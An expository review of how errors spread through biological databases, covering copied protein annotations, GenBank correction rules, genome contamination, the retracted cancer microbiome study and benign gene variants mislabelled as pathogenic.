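Few copied annotations contain a misspelling that makes them easy to trace. In *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) used ordinary sentences as markers instead. They extracted the comments from almost every major release of Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL and recorded which entries contained each sentence at each date. Repetition was normal. One 2012 release of TrEMBL had about 26.7 million sentences, only 8,131 of them distinct. Much of this repetition is deliberate, because UniProt's curators standardise the text of similar entries.

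The team then looked for sentences that had disappeared from the entry where they first appeared but remained in others. They found 8,355, and 3,835 were still in the 2012 release. A surviving sentence isn't always wrong. For example, UniProt moved one statement about an unusual amino acid from the comments to another part of the record but missed nine entries, where the statement was in the wrong place but biologically correct.

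To find out how many of the surviving copies were wrong, the team examined the history of 122. In 36 cases (30%), the correction to the original entry should also have been applied to the copy. Another 29 copies had missed only a change that did not affect the meaning, such as a grammatical correction. The team judged 28 to be accurate and could not classify the other 29, because there was too little evidence or the sentence appeared in more than 100 entries.

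The 30% probably overstates the problem that users faced in 2012. The team also drew a more systematic sample of 65 sentences, spread evenly by length, and judged 25% of them wrong. Of the 32 still in the database, only four were clearly wrong, though another ten were uncertain. These judgements are partly subjective. UniProt's help desk checked three, agreed with two and did not have enough biological knowledge to settle the third.

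One of the wrong sentences stated that a bacterial protein might be essential for making lipopolysaccharides, large molecules in the outer membrane of many bacteria. Curators removed the sentence from the original entry and added a warning that biologists had once believed this. The sentence stayed in a second entry for ten more releases, or about three years.

Bell and Lord (2017), in *On patterns and re-use in bioinformatics databases*, found surviving sentences in five more databases. Some can be found only by comparing databases. One sentence appeared in about 1999 in PRINTS, a collection of protein sequence patterns, and a year later in InterPro, which draws on PRINTS. PRINTS eventually removed it, but InterPro kept it and by then had it in a second entry. Someone looking only at InterPro would see no sign of a problem.

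The method matches only identical sentences, so it misses a copy if even one comma has been corrected. Bell and Lord suspect that database staff also reword borrowed text to avoid copyright problems, which would hide the copying. Conversely, two curators can write the same short sentence independently. Repeated text is therefore useful for finding suspicious entries but a poor substitute for a record of where each statement came from.

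### How many GenBank records name a source

Since 2006, GenBank submitters have been able to enter the evidence for an annotation in a field called "inference", and they can also use a free-text note. Goudey and colleagues examined 123 million bacterial records and found structured information about the annotation's source in 73% of them, which left about 34 million without any.

About 10% of the records with a source (9 million) pointed to a sequence record that a database had since removed or merged with another. Goudey and colleagues treat this as a minimum estimate of how many annotations have missed a correction, but it may not be a minimum, because databases also remove or merge duplicate records, and an annotation copied from a duplicate may still be correct. The count also leaves out sources that are still in the database but whose annotations have changed. Such changes are hard to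 detect because many records don't give the version of their source.

The 73% was higher than earlier work had suggested, but the team still considered it almost impossible in practice to trace annotations and pass on corrections. Submitters write the information in different formats, and some of it is in free text that software can't easily read. A curator who corrects a record also needs to find all its copies, but the links only point from a copy to its source. Software could reverse the links to list the copies, but it would miss every copy that names no source.

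Corrections spread well where databases keep explicit links between records. When one record generates another within the same family of databases, as a gene record does its protein record, an update to the first usually reaches the second in the same release. Databases have no such mechanism for correcting an annotation borrowed from a similar sequence.

Databases also lose information about how good the original match was. Annotation software often calculates a confidence score for a prediction, but Goudey and colleagues note that databases rarely store it. The next annotator then cannot tell a weak guess from a near-perfect match.

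### Why only submitters can correct an archive

Even with a complete list of copies, GenBank's staff could not correct them, because the records belong to the people who submitted them. This rule is sensible because an archive preserves what researchers reported, so later readers can see what a study claimed. If others could rewrite the records, they might also replace correct annotations with wrong ones.

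A correction can be as simple as an email. The SI Barcode Network's *Updating Existing GenBank Records*, a guide for researchers who submit DNA sequences, explains that only people listed as a sequence's authors can update its record. Anyone else must copy one of the authors into the email and ask for their authorisation. This works if an author is still reachable and interested, but the author of an old record may have retired or moved to another field.

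Bidartondo and about 250 other signatories complained about this in a letter to *Science*, *Preserving accuracy in GenBank* (2008). They argued that the system could not last because authors eventually leave the field. GenBank already let third parties submit a new annotation of an existing sequence, but the signatories thought this made matters worse because it added a second record of the same sequence without correcting the first. They wanted other researchers to be able to add improved annotations supported by published, peer-reviewed work, so that each record would build up a "community-curated, cumulative" history.

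The proposal met resistance. Even the team behind EcoliWiki, a community-edited website about the bacterium *E. coli*, warned in its *Letter to Science about wikifying genome information* that opening GenBank to community editing could be quite disruptive, because users have settled expectations of it. The team preferred to keep community annotations on separate sites that GenBank could link to. The proposal's signatories had already rejected links to outside databases as a short-term solution, because nobody could guarantee that those databases would last. When Goudey and colleagues reviewed the system in 2022, GenBank still relied on submitters for corrections.

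The rule has a larger effect on copied errors than on isolated ones. If ten groups have copied a wrong annotation, a biologist who discovers it has to ask all ten to correct it, and any of them can ignore the request. RefSeq's staff can correct their own version, but the protein then has different names in the two databases, and a later similarity search may find both.

### A model of accumulating errors

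Because so few trails survive, some researchers have modeled the spread of errors mathematically. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) builds on a model the group first published in 2002. The model treats repeated annotation transfer as a chain of random events. At each step, the new annotation may be wrong because the source was wrong or because the two proteins have different functions despite their similarity.

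The first version of the model, from 2002, described a simple database. Audit summarises its main result as a systematic deterioration in the quality of the database. Errors accumulate because each copy keeps the mistakes of its source and can add another. The 2005 version covered databases organised in a hierarchy and compared the quality of annotations at different levels. The model shows how errors would build up under given assumptions, but how fast this happens in real databases depends on error rates that biologists know only roughly.

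A calculation much simpler than the model of Gilks and colleagues shows why late corrections achieve so little. Suppose a database starts with n₀ records, of which a share q₀ is wrong. Each new record copies the annotation of a randomly chosen existing record. If that annotation is correct, the copy becomes wrong with probability c. If it is wrong, the copy is wrong too, and nobody corrects any records.

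Let G be the expected number of correct records when the database has n records. The next record is correct with probability (1 − c)G/n, so G grows approximately as n to the power 1 − c. Dividing by n gives the share of correct records:

$$\frac{G}{n}\approx(1-q_0)\left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{c}$$

If 10,000 original records contain 200 errors (q₀ = 2%) and the collection grows to a million records by copying, with a 5% chance of a new error at each copy, the correct share falls to 0.98 × (1/100)^0.05, or about 78%. The other 22% are wrong, a much higher share than either the 2% starting error rate or the 5% copying error rate. This is because the records are on average between four and five copying steps away from an original, and each step can add an error.

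The same assumptions allow a comparison of several remedies:

| Remedy | Wrong records out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| None | about 221,600 |
| Correct the 200 original errors | about 221,400 |
| Correct the 200 errors and update everything copied from them | about 205,700 |
| Copy only from the 10,000 original records | about 68,500 |

Correcting every original error repairs only 0.02% of the records. A complete trail of sources makes it possible to update the copies too, which repairs about 80 times as many. Even then, most of the errors remain because they arose during copying. The last remedy prevents long chains, so each new record has only one chance to pick up a copying error, on top of any error in its source. This takes much less information than a full trail, since an annotator only has to know whether a record is an original or a copy.

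The figures are illustrative and sensitive to c. If copying introduces an error 1% of the time, about 6% of the records end up wrong, compared with 38% if it does so 10% of the time. Real software also looks for the closest match instead of choosing at random. As a database grows, new sequences have closer relatives to copy from, which should make copying safer. Copying only from original records would often mean using a more distant relative, so the last figure in the table is optimistic.

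Another possible remedy is to refuse to copy doubtful annotations. Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications*, proposed attaching a probability to each predicted function so that annotators could stop the less reliable ones from spreading. In a test on 28,088 enzymes, their better method gave 96% of them its highest confidence, and only 0.2% of those predictions disagreed with the existing annotation. Copying from the closest match produced about twice as many errors for the same number of proteins. But they assumed, as in the DeepECtransformer test, that the existing annotations were correct.

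### Estimating error rates by adding errors

The error rate of a real database is hard to measure without laboratory tests. Jones and colleagues tried to estimate it indirectly by adding errors deliberately and seeing how much worse the database became. They studied annotations that use the Gene Ontology (GO), a shared vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. Every annotation in their March 2006 database had an evidence code. The code ISS meant that a curator had inferred the function from sequence similarity.

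They began with 59,251 sequences whose annotations were based on other kinds of evidence. For each one, they used BLAST to find similar sequences and compared the GO terms. They measured precision, the share of the matching sequence's terms that the first sequence also had, and kept the match with the highest precision.

Similar proteins can have different terms because their functions really differ or because an annotation is wrong. To separate the two, the team replaced a random 2% of the matching sequences' terms with errors and measured the precision again. They repeated this at every even percentage up to 40%, with 100 runs at each level, and fitted a straight line to the results. They then estimated how high the precision would be without any errors and extended the line back to that point. The estimated error rate is

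$$E=\frac{M-B}{|m|}$$

where M is the estimated precision of an error-free database, B is the precision given by the line before any errors were added, and m is the slope of the line.

For annotations not based on similarity, B was 0.758 and the slope was −0.706. The team first estimated M by assuming that any two sequences with at least one term in common would agree completely if there were no errors, which gave an M of 0.882 and an error rate of 18%. They also estimated it by assuming that UniProt's curated annotations had no errors and using the precision between pairs of them, which gave an M of 0.851 and an error rate of 13%. For annotations with the ISS code, both methods gave an error rate of 49%. The overall estimate for the database was 28% to 30%.

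Jones and colleagues acknowledged that both assumptions about M are doubtful. Proteins that share one function often differ in another, and an earlier study had estimated that 33% to 43% of Swiss-Prot annotations contained errors. The method also counts only exact matches, so it treats a correct term as a mismatch if it is more general than its counterpart, or if it describes a real function not yet recorded for the other protein.

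The straight line may also overstate the error rates. The added errors reduced precision almost in proportion to the number of correct matches that remained. If the existing errors had the same effect on an error-free database, the error rate would be 1 − B/M. With the team's measurements, that gives about 31% for the similarity-based annotations and 11% to 14% for the others. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the similarity-based annotations have a much higher error rate under both calculations.

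The higher error rate of similarity-based annotations is consistent with errors spreading by copying, but mistakes made during a single transfer could also explain it. Jones and colleagues wanted to test directly whether errors had been copied by finding the annotation each curator had relied on. The database linked similarity-based annotations to outside records, but one record could correspond to several sequences, so the team could not tell which annotation had been the source.

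They recommended that curators avoid copying an annotation that was itself based on similarity, or at least trace it back to other evidence and check that the evidence applies to the new protein. The GO annotation project at the European Bioinformatics Institute already followed a similar rule. When its curators transferred annotations between similar sequences, they did not copy ISS annotations or those that software had assigned without a curator's review.

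## Contaminated genomes and a retracted cancer study

The errors described so far have mostly been wrong annotations of real sequences. A sequence can also be wrong itself, because part of it comes from another species. Human DNA in bacterial genomes is a common example. This contamination helped produce the false results of a well-known cancer study. At least a dozen other papers had reused the study's data by the time the journal retracted it.

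### How human DNA gets into a bacterial genome

To sequence a bacterium, a laboratory extracts its DNA, and a machine reads it in millions of short pieces called reads. Software then joins overlapping reads into longer stretches called contigs. Most published genomes are drafts, which are still in separate contigs rather than complete chromosomes.

Human DNA is present in nearly every laboratory, and traces often end up in the sample. Human reads don't overlap with bacterial ones, so they form separate small contigs. Laboratories try to remove them by comparing everything with the human reference genome, but this misses any sequence the reference lacks. Breitwieser, Pertea and colleagues (2019), in *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins*, argue that much of the contamination gets through this way. Some human sequences occur thousands of times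 with small variations, and the reference genome of the time contained only a few of the copies. When the team aligned one person's reads to it, most positions had about 100 reads, but one repeat had over 157,000. Repeats are also the human sequences most likely to form contigs, because a trace of human DNA contains too few reads from any other region to assemble.

Breitwieser and colleagues searched for human DNA in all 129,839 genomes of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) in a 2018 release of RefSeq. They compared the genomes with statistical profiles of human repeats and with the human reference genome, and found human sequence in 2,250 of them, nearly all drafts. Of the contaminated contigs, 92% had fewer than 1,000 letters. The share of assemblies with human DNA rose from 0.7% in 2015 to 2.8% in 2018.

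Gene-finding software had then translated some of these contigs into proteins that don't exist. The team found 3,437 such entries in the protein databases NR and TrEMBL. Because the same few repeats had contaminated many genomes, almost identical "proteins" appeared in distantly related bacteria, which would normally suggest that they do something important. Of these entries, 183 were named "Nef attachable domain protein", after a human protein entry that was itself a translated repeat. Curators had withdrawn the human gene, but its protein entry and the bacterial ones were still in the databases.

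### Two million contaminated sequences

Biologists had known about the problem for years. Longo, O'Neill and O'Neill (2011), in *Abundant Human DNA Contamination Identified in Non-Primate Genome Databases*, found human sequence in 492 of 2,749 databases for species other than primates. Kryukov and Imanishi (2016), in *Human Contamination in Public Genome Assemblies*, found human DNA in 154 assemblies. Most of it had been in the human reference genome for over a decade, so a routine comparison could have caught it.

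In *Terminating contamination*, Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) looked for contamination by any species. Using BLAST to compare every sequence in RefSeq with every other would take about 30,000 years of processor time. Their program, Conterminator, instead cuts the sequences into pieces of 1,000 letters and first compares only pieces that share a 24-letter string. It looks for stretches of at least 100 letters that are at least 90% identical in organisms from different kingdoms, such as an animal and a bacterium. Such matches hardly ever occur naturally. When a contig shorter than 20,000 letters matches a longer one from another kingdom, Conterminator reports the short one as contamination.

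The program reported 2,161,746 contaminated sequences in GenBank (0.54% of entries) and 114,035 in RefSeq (0.34%). These are probably underestimates, because the search excluded contamination within a kingdom, such as one bacterium's DNA in another's genome. Even the well-studied reference genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* contained about 4,000 letters of *E. coli* DNA.

The most contaminated genome in RefSeq was the turkey's, with 6,698 contaminated fragments. Steinegger and Salzberg told the researchers who had assembled it, and they released a clean version. *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* describes a newer screening tool, which in April 2023 found 36.8 billion letters of suspected contamination in GenBank, including 2.9 million annotated proteins. Despite corrections like the turkey's, the contaminated share of the database had stayed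 about the same over time.

### How software finds bacteria in human DNA

To find out which microbes are in a sample, researchers often sequence all its DNA and compare the reads with a database of microbial genomes. Kraken, a widely used program for this, looks for exact matches of at least 31 letters. If a bacterial genome in the database contains a human repeat, and the database does not include the human genome, Kraken will assign reads from that repeat to the bacterium. The bacterium's read count will then depend on how much human DNA is in the sample, and the bacterium may not be there.

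Even one short contig of human DNA in a microbial genome can attract many human reads if it contains a common repeat. Alu repeats alone make up about 10% of the human genome. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that they would not be surprised if a single contaminated genome attracted hundreds of thousands of reads from a typical tumour sample.

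Contaminated protein databases cause the same problem. Breitwieser and colleagues cut the human genome into 19 million artificial reads and compared them with the protein database NR. About 411,000 reads closely matched a protein, and more than 21% of those matched proteins from bacteria, including the one that causes tuberculosis. Such a search could badly mislead a doctor trying to diagnose an infection.

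### The cancer microbiome study

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) looked for microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of sequencing data from tumours, normal tissue and blood. They took the reads that had not matched the human reference genome and used Kraken to compare them with about 60,000 microbial genomes. This gave them read counts for 1,993 genera (groups of closely related species) in 17,625 samples. They normalised the counts to adjust for technical differences between samples, then trained classifiers to recognise each type of cancer.

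Most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. Some used only the microbial DNA in a patient's blood, which suggested a new kind of blood test. The study was important to the founding of the company Micronoma. Other researchers downloaded both the raw and the normalised tables.

However, the classifiers relied on odd organisms. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most important genus for recognising bladder cancer was *Leucothrix*, which lives mainly on seaweed. For prostate cancer it was *Ignicoccus*, which lives in hot vents on the sea floor.

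### Human reads counted as microbes

These organisms led Gihawi, Ge and colleagues to reanalyse the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023). The team included Salzberg, whose laboratory had developed Kraken and worked on both of the recent contamination surveys. They downloaded 1,255 of the original samples from three types of cancer and compared the supposedly non-human reads with a newer, complete human genome. On average, between 1.4 and 3.3 million reads per sample were human. Poore and colleagues had compared these reads with a database that contained many draft bacterial genomes but not the human genome.

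Gihawi and colleagues traced the effect in one bladder tumour by running its reads against different databases:

| Database | *Streptococcus* | *Waddlia* |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 327,985 | 20,673 |
| All genomes of the genus, including drafts | 1,434,287 | 197,811 |
| The same genomes plus the human genome | 10,792 | 174 |
| Complete microbial genomes plus the human genome | 1 | 0 |

At least 98% of the reads used for the second row matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database removed over 99% of them, and leaving out the draft genomes removed nearly all the rest.

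In the table, 98.5% of the bladder cancer counts of ten reads or more were at least ten times too high. Ge and colleagues later extended the comparison to 4,550 samples and found that half of the counts were at least 56 times too high.

Ge and colleagues found the same fault in a second TCGA study, which had reported fungi in many cancers. One sample seemed to contain 54,641 reads from the fungus *Malassezia globosa*, but they found only four. Nearly all the original matches were to two short contigs in the fungal genome that were actually human DNA. The American database centre removed both contigs in December 2023.

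### A correction that gave away the cancer type

The second fault was in the normalisation. Several centres had sequenced the TCGA samples with different equipment and procedures, so a classifier could learn to distinguish samples by centre instead of by disease. Poore and colleagues tried to prevent this with Voom-SNM, a method that takes logarithms of the counts and then adjusts them for technical differences. Zero has no logarithm, so such methods first add a small number, which turns the zeros into values that later steps can change.

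A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose no sample contains any reads from a certain virus. Adding 0.5 to each count and taking the base-2 logarithm gives −1 for every sample. Suppose also that centre 1 finds four times as many microbial reads overall as centre 2. To make the centres comparable, the correction subtracts 2 (the base-2 logarithm of 4) from all of centre 1's values, including those for the virus.

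| Sample | Cancer | Centre | Virus reads | After logarithm | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | C | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A classifier can now identify cancer A perfectly with the rule "below −2", even though nobody has the virus. The rule identifies the sequencing centre. If centre 2 sequenced a new patient with cancer A, that patient's value would be −1 and the rule would fail.

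The real method is more complicated, and Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where it went wrong. But the centres did handle different cancers. Zhu and colleagues point out that the data for ten cancer types, including the rare adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina.

Adrenocortical carcinoma also provides the clearest example of the fault. The most important feature for identifying this cancer was *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimps. All 79 tumour samples had zero reads from this virus, as did every other sample in the study except one, which had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 had the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of the more than 17,000 other samples had a value that low, so a simple cutoff would find 90% of the adrenocortical tumours with few false positives. The sequencing centre alone can't have caused this, because nine other cancers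 were sequenced only at the same centre. The normalisation also corrected for the hospital that supplied each sample, and hospitals differed in the cancers they supplied.

To test how much of the accuracy came from normalisation, Gihawi and colleagues selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data held nothing for a classifier to learn. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values from the original study and ran its classification code on the resulting table of 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. The typical classifier found 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the new classifier did at least as well as the published one. This is very strong evidence that normalisation had created a signal, though it doesn't rule out a weaker real one elsewhere in the data.

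### The authors' defence

The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, replied in February 2024 with *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They checked their database with Conterminator and found human sequence in only 583 of 59,963 genomes, or about 1%. When they removed every genus with a contaminated genome, the classifiers worked about as well as before. Even 1% can still matter, because a single repeat can attract a huge number of reads. The figure may also be too low, since the team's own new screening program found twice as many contaminated genomes as Conterminator in the smaller of the study's two databases.

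They attributed the lower counts in the reanalysis mainly to the newer human genome, which they couldn't have used in 2020 because it didn't exist yet. In their own test, filtering with it removed 631 million reads that had previously counted as microbial. Those reads matched human DNA, so the result still supports the main criticism, whether or not contaminated bacterial genomes were to blame.

The original study had also used a second method with a different database, and Sepich-Poore and colleagues calculated that it would misclassify only 0.003% of human reads as microbial. But the head and neck cancer samples in the reanalysis had about 775 million reads each, so even this error rate would add roughly 23,000 false microbial reads to a sample. By comparison, most genera had almost no reads after careful filtering.

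The team replied that the normalisation method had never been given the cancer type. They accepted that the type could in theory have leaked in through the centre and hospital, but thought the effect was minimal, mainly because classifiers trained within a single centre performed equally well on raw and normalised data. This doesn't settle the matter, because the published classifiers were trained on samples from all the centres together, and a comparison within one centre can't detect leaks caused by differences between centres. Samples from one centre also came from different hospitals, so even the raw data could contain clues to the cancer type that had nothing to do with microbes.

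Their best argument was a new analysis with much stricter filtering. Its classifiers used only 294 genera that had passed several checks, and they still distinguished the cancers well. Real microbial differences could explain this, but so could contamination that varied between hospitals or laboratories. Ge and colleagues thought most of the common species left after filtering were contaminants. *E. coli* appeared in 4,440 of their 5,734 samples, and baker's yeast in 2,312. They found no evidence of a microbial community in any type of cancer, though they did not examine every species. They did confirm some known links. Human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, had more than 1,000 reads in 50 of 64 cervical tumours.

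### Why the accuracy was convincing

Testing the classifier on samples it wasn't trained on offered little protection here. Researchers usually trust a classifier that passes this test, because it can't have memorised the test samples. But the normalised table covered all the samples, so the false signal was in the test samples as well as the training samples.

The study's precautions against laboratory contamination also made the result look more like a robust biological signal. Poore and colleagues' filters discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data, and the classifiers still worked. But a signal created by normalisation can survive the loss of most of the real data, because it doesn't depend on the reads. *Hepandensovirus* was the top feature for adrenocortical carcinoma in the most strictly filtered version of the table.

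Near-perfect accuracy for dozens of cancers should have raised suspicion, because each sample contained so few microbial reads. Even papillomavirus, a proven cause of cervical cancer, was not abundant in every cervical tumour. Zhu and colleagues blame a gap between disciplines. Cancer researchers borrowed a method designed for human gene activity without realising how badly it suits tables that are mostly zeros, while microbiologists often didn't know how TCGA had collected its samples.

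Sepich-Poore and colleagues ran control tests that shuffled the counts or the cancer labels, and accuracy fell as it should. Such controls can't distinguish a real signal from a leaked one, because shuffling breaks the link between the data and the cancer type in both cases. The all-zero table was a better test because it contained no real signal.

### The retraction and the papers that reused the data

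The study appeared online on 11 March 2020. The first critical preprint came in January 2023, according to the blog post *Cancer microbiome drama*, and Gihawi and colleagues posted their full reanalysis on 31 July 2023, more than three years after publication. *Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024. According to the retraction notice, which appears in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert reviewers confirmed that some of the findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction, but Rob Knight, who led the study, maintained that its major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

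By then other papers had cited the study 610 times. Most citations don't involve reusing the data, but Gihawi and colleagues named 12 papers that had reused it and put the total at more than a dozen. Becker's Hospital Review mentions dozens of groups. The harm probably varied, since most of the 12 papers were about microbes in tumours but one mainly presented a way to estimate the number of immune cells in a sample.

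At least two of the 12 have since received formal notices. One had used the normalised table to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. After the *Nature* retraction, its authors repeated the analysis with an updated method, could not reproduce their results and withdrew the paper, as Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) explain in their *Retraction Note*. This is much more direct evidence that an error spread than the enzyme records provide, because the source of the data is known and the results changed on reanalysis. The other paper linked microbes to survival in adrenocortical carcinoma. Its journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2024), and the authors agreed to reanalyse their data.

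The data also spread through cBioPortal, a website where researchers can explore cancer datasets. Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues had used the microbial data from there in a paper on mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. They later kept their overall conclusions but warned that some of the specific genera might be wrong (2025, *Correction*). They had known contamination was a risk and had checked their list of genera for it, but they checked it against the supplementary information of the paper that *Nature* later retracted.

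## Harmless gene variants labelled as causes of disease

The cancer microbiome data misled other researchers. A wrong label on a gene variant can also affect patients and their relatives if a genetic testing laboratory relies on it. A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence. Everyone has many, and most are harmless. A laboratory that finds one in a gene linked to a patient's illness must decide whether the variant causes disease (pathogenic), is harmless (benign) or could be either (a variant of uncertain significance). One laboratory rarely sees enough carriers to decide alone, so it consults published studies and databases of variants that others have classified.

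### How five variants got their labels

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, affects about 1 in 500 people. It is best known for killing young athletes, although some people with it have no symptoms. Doctors find a genetic cause in more than a third of patients and can then test relatives for the same variant.

In the 2000s, researchers usually looked for these causes by taking a group of patients and sequencing a few genes already linked to their disease. They then checked a comparison group of unrelated people for the patients' variants. If nobody in that group had a variant, they reported it as a probable cause. Staff at the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a commercial catalogue compiled from published articles, then listed it as a "disease-causing mutation".

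Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, traced five such variants back to the studies that first reported them:

| Gene and variant | First report | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TNNI3* P82S | United States, 2002 | 31 | 85 |
| *TNNT2* K247R | Spain, 2003 | 30 | 200 |
| *MYBPC3* G278E | France, 2003 | 197 | 100 |
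| *OBSCN* R4344Q | Japan, 2007 | 144 | 288 |
| *JPH2* G505S | Japan, 2007 | 195 | 236 |

The codes describe the change in the protein. In G278E, for example, the 278th amino acid is glutamic acid (E) instead of glycine (G).

All five variants are far more common in Black Americans than in white Americans. Depending on the variant, 2.9% to 27.1% of Black Americans carry it, compared with 0.02% to 2.9% of white Americans. None of the original studies was designed to include people of African ancestry.

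A short calculation shows why this mattered. Each person has two copies of the gene, so if a share p of all copies has the variant, a comparison group of N people will miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^{2N}$$

G278E has an allele frequency of 0.0157 in Black Americans and 0.000122 in white Americans. The chance that the variant is absent from a group of 100 people is therefore 98% if they are all white, but only 4% if they are all Black. Most of the patients in the French study were European, but one of its authors later confirmed that some had African ancestry. If the comparison group was almost entirely European, a harmless variant could easily appear only among the patients. Manrai and colleagues calculated that a comparison group of 200 people, only 20 of them Black, would have had about a 50% chance of preventing the mistake.

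### Seven wrong reports

The team then searched the records of the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine in Boston. Between 2005 and 2007, the laboratory gave seven patients reports that described P82S or G278E as "pathogenic" or "presumed pathogenic". Five of the patients had African ancestry, and the records did not give the ancestry of the other two. In five of the seven reports, the variant was the most serious finding. Between 2005 and 2008, six more patients received reports that described one of the two variants as debated or of unknown significance. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

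Of these 13 patients, 12 already had a diagnosis of the disease or signs of it, so the reports probably didn't cause many healthy people to be treated as patients. The greater risk was to the patients' relatives. A relative with the variant might have given up sport and had years of unnecessary heart checks. A relative without it might have stopped having checks, which is more dangerous because the real cause in that family was still unknown. A wrong label could also have influenced the decision to implant a defibrillator in a young athlete with a slightly thickened heart.

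The records did not show whether anyone contacted the families again, so the harm is unknown. Seven is a small number, but the records came from a single laboratory where only 8% of patients were Black. The wrong labels clearly passed from the research literature into patients' reports, although Manrai and colleagues don't say whether the laboratory took them from HGMD or directly from the articles. In 2016 HGMD still listed four of the five variants as disease-causing, and it had added a question mark to the fifth in 2012.

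### More carriers than patients

The strongest evidence against these labels is simple arithmetic. A variant's penetrance is the share of its carriers who have the disease. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{variant})=\frac{P(\text{variant}\mid\text{disease})\,P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{variant})}\le\frac{P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{variant})}$$

The inequality holds because at most all of the patients can have the variant.

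About 27% of Black Americans carry K247R, the most common of the five. Among 10,000 Black Americans, roughly 20 have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and 2,710 carry the variant. Even if all 20 patients were carriers, fewer than 1% of carriers would have the disease. About 3% carry G278E, and the same calculation puts the share of its carriers with the disease below 7%. The true figures must be much lower, since many different variants cause this disease.

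The argument can't exclude a small increase in risk, and it depends on a good estimate of how common the disease is. It also works only for fairly common variants. Dilated cardiomyopathy, another heart muscle disease, affects about 1 in 2,500 people. *Analyses of more than 60,000 exomes questions the role of numerous genes* points out that a dataset of 60,706 people should include about 25 cases. A variant found in up to 25 people in the dataset could therefore still be a fully penetrant cause.

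### What large population datasets corrected

Researchers could not make this comparison reliably until they had sequences from thousands of people. Manrai and colleagues used the Exome Sequencing Project, which in 2012 released data on 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans. Those data included 94 variants that HGMD listed as causes of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The five variants in the table accounted for 74% of the excess of supposed disease carriers.

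The Exome Aggregation Consortium (ExAC) then combined data on the protein-coding DNA of 60,706 people. *Analysis of protein-coding genetic variation in 60,706 humans* (Lek, Karczewski and colleagues, 2016) found that the average participant had about 54 variants listed as causing disease in HGMD or ClinVar, another database. About 41 of these had a frequency above 1% in at least one population, which is implausibly high for a variant that causes a rare disease.

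The team reviewed the evidence for 192 of the common variants and found enough to link only nine to disease. Another 163 met the criteria for benign or likely benign. Laboratory experiments had seemed to link 18 of the variants to disease, so even experimental support did not guarantee that a label was correct. The team could directly check in people one variant, possibly among the 192, that researchers had blamed for a fatal childhood liver disease. Four ExAC participants had two copies of it, which should cause the disease, but none had a history of liver disease.

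By December 2015 the source databases had reclassified 126 of the 163 variants. This is a much better record than the protein database NR had with its wrong enzyme annotations. Peter Stenson, who works on HGMD, was one of the ExAC paper's authors, which may have helped.

Many other doubtful labels remained. *Reassessment of Mendelian gene pathogenicity using 7,855 cardiomyopathy cases* reports that 11.7% of ExAC participants had a variant that HGMD linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, nearly 60 times the share of people who have the disease. Only 6.5% of the listed variants were clearly too common to be strong causes, but a few common variants can account for many carriers. More recently, the team behind *GDC*, a database of hearing-loss variants, reclassified 640 variants from HGMD's disease-causing categories as benign or likely benign, 467 of them because they were too common.

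ExAC's successor, gnomAD, is larger still, but its coverage of ancestries remains uneven. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* (Sharo, Zou and colleagues, 2023) used a version with about seven times as many people of European ancestry as of African ancestry.

### Shared criteria and visible disagreement

In 2015 two American professional bodies published shared criteria for classifying variants. Like the evidence codes in protein databases, the criteria distinguish kinds of evidence, but they also weight each kind and set rules for combining them. Each variant is then placed in one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain, likely pathogenic or pathogenic. Agreement between laboratories rose from 71% in 2016 to 84% in 2020.

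Under the criteria, a frequency above 5% is enough by itself to call a variant benign. A 2018 revision applied this threshold to each continental population separately, because a variant that is common in only one population can look rare in a worldwide average. G278E falls below 5% even in Black Americans, but another criterion treats a frequency higher than the disease would allow as strong evidence that a variant is benign. Kobayashi, Yang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Pathogenic variant burden in the ExAC database* that this limit is difficult to determine and that laboratories have usually set cautious thresholds.

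ClinVar, a free database that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2013, made disagreements about variants easier to see. By April 2026 it held 6.8 million submissions on 4.5 million variants from 3,332 submitters. Like GenBank, it doesn't independently verify submissions. But a laboratory that disagrees with a classification can submit its own for the same variant, without the first submitter's permission. The record then shows who submitted each classification and when, and whether the classifications conflict.

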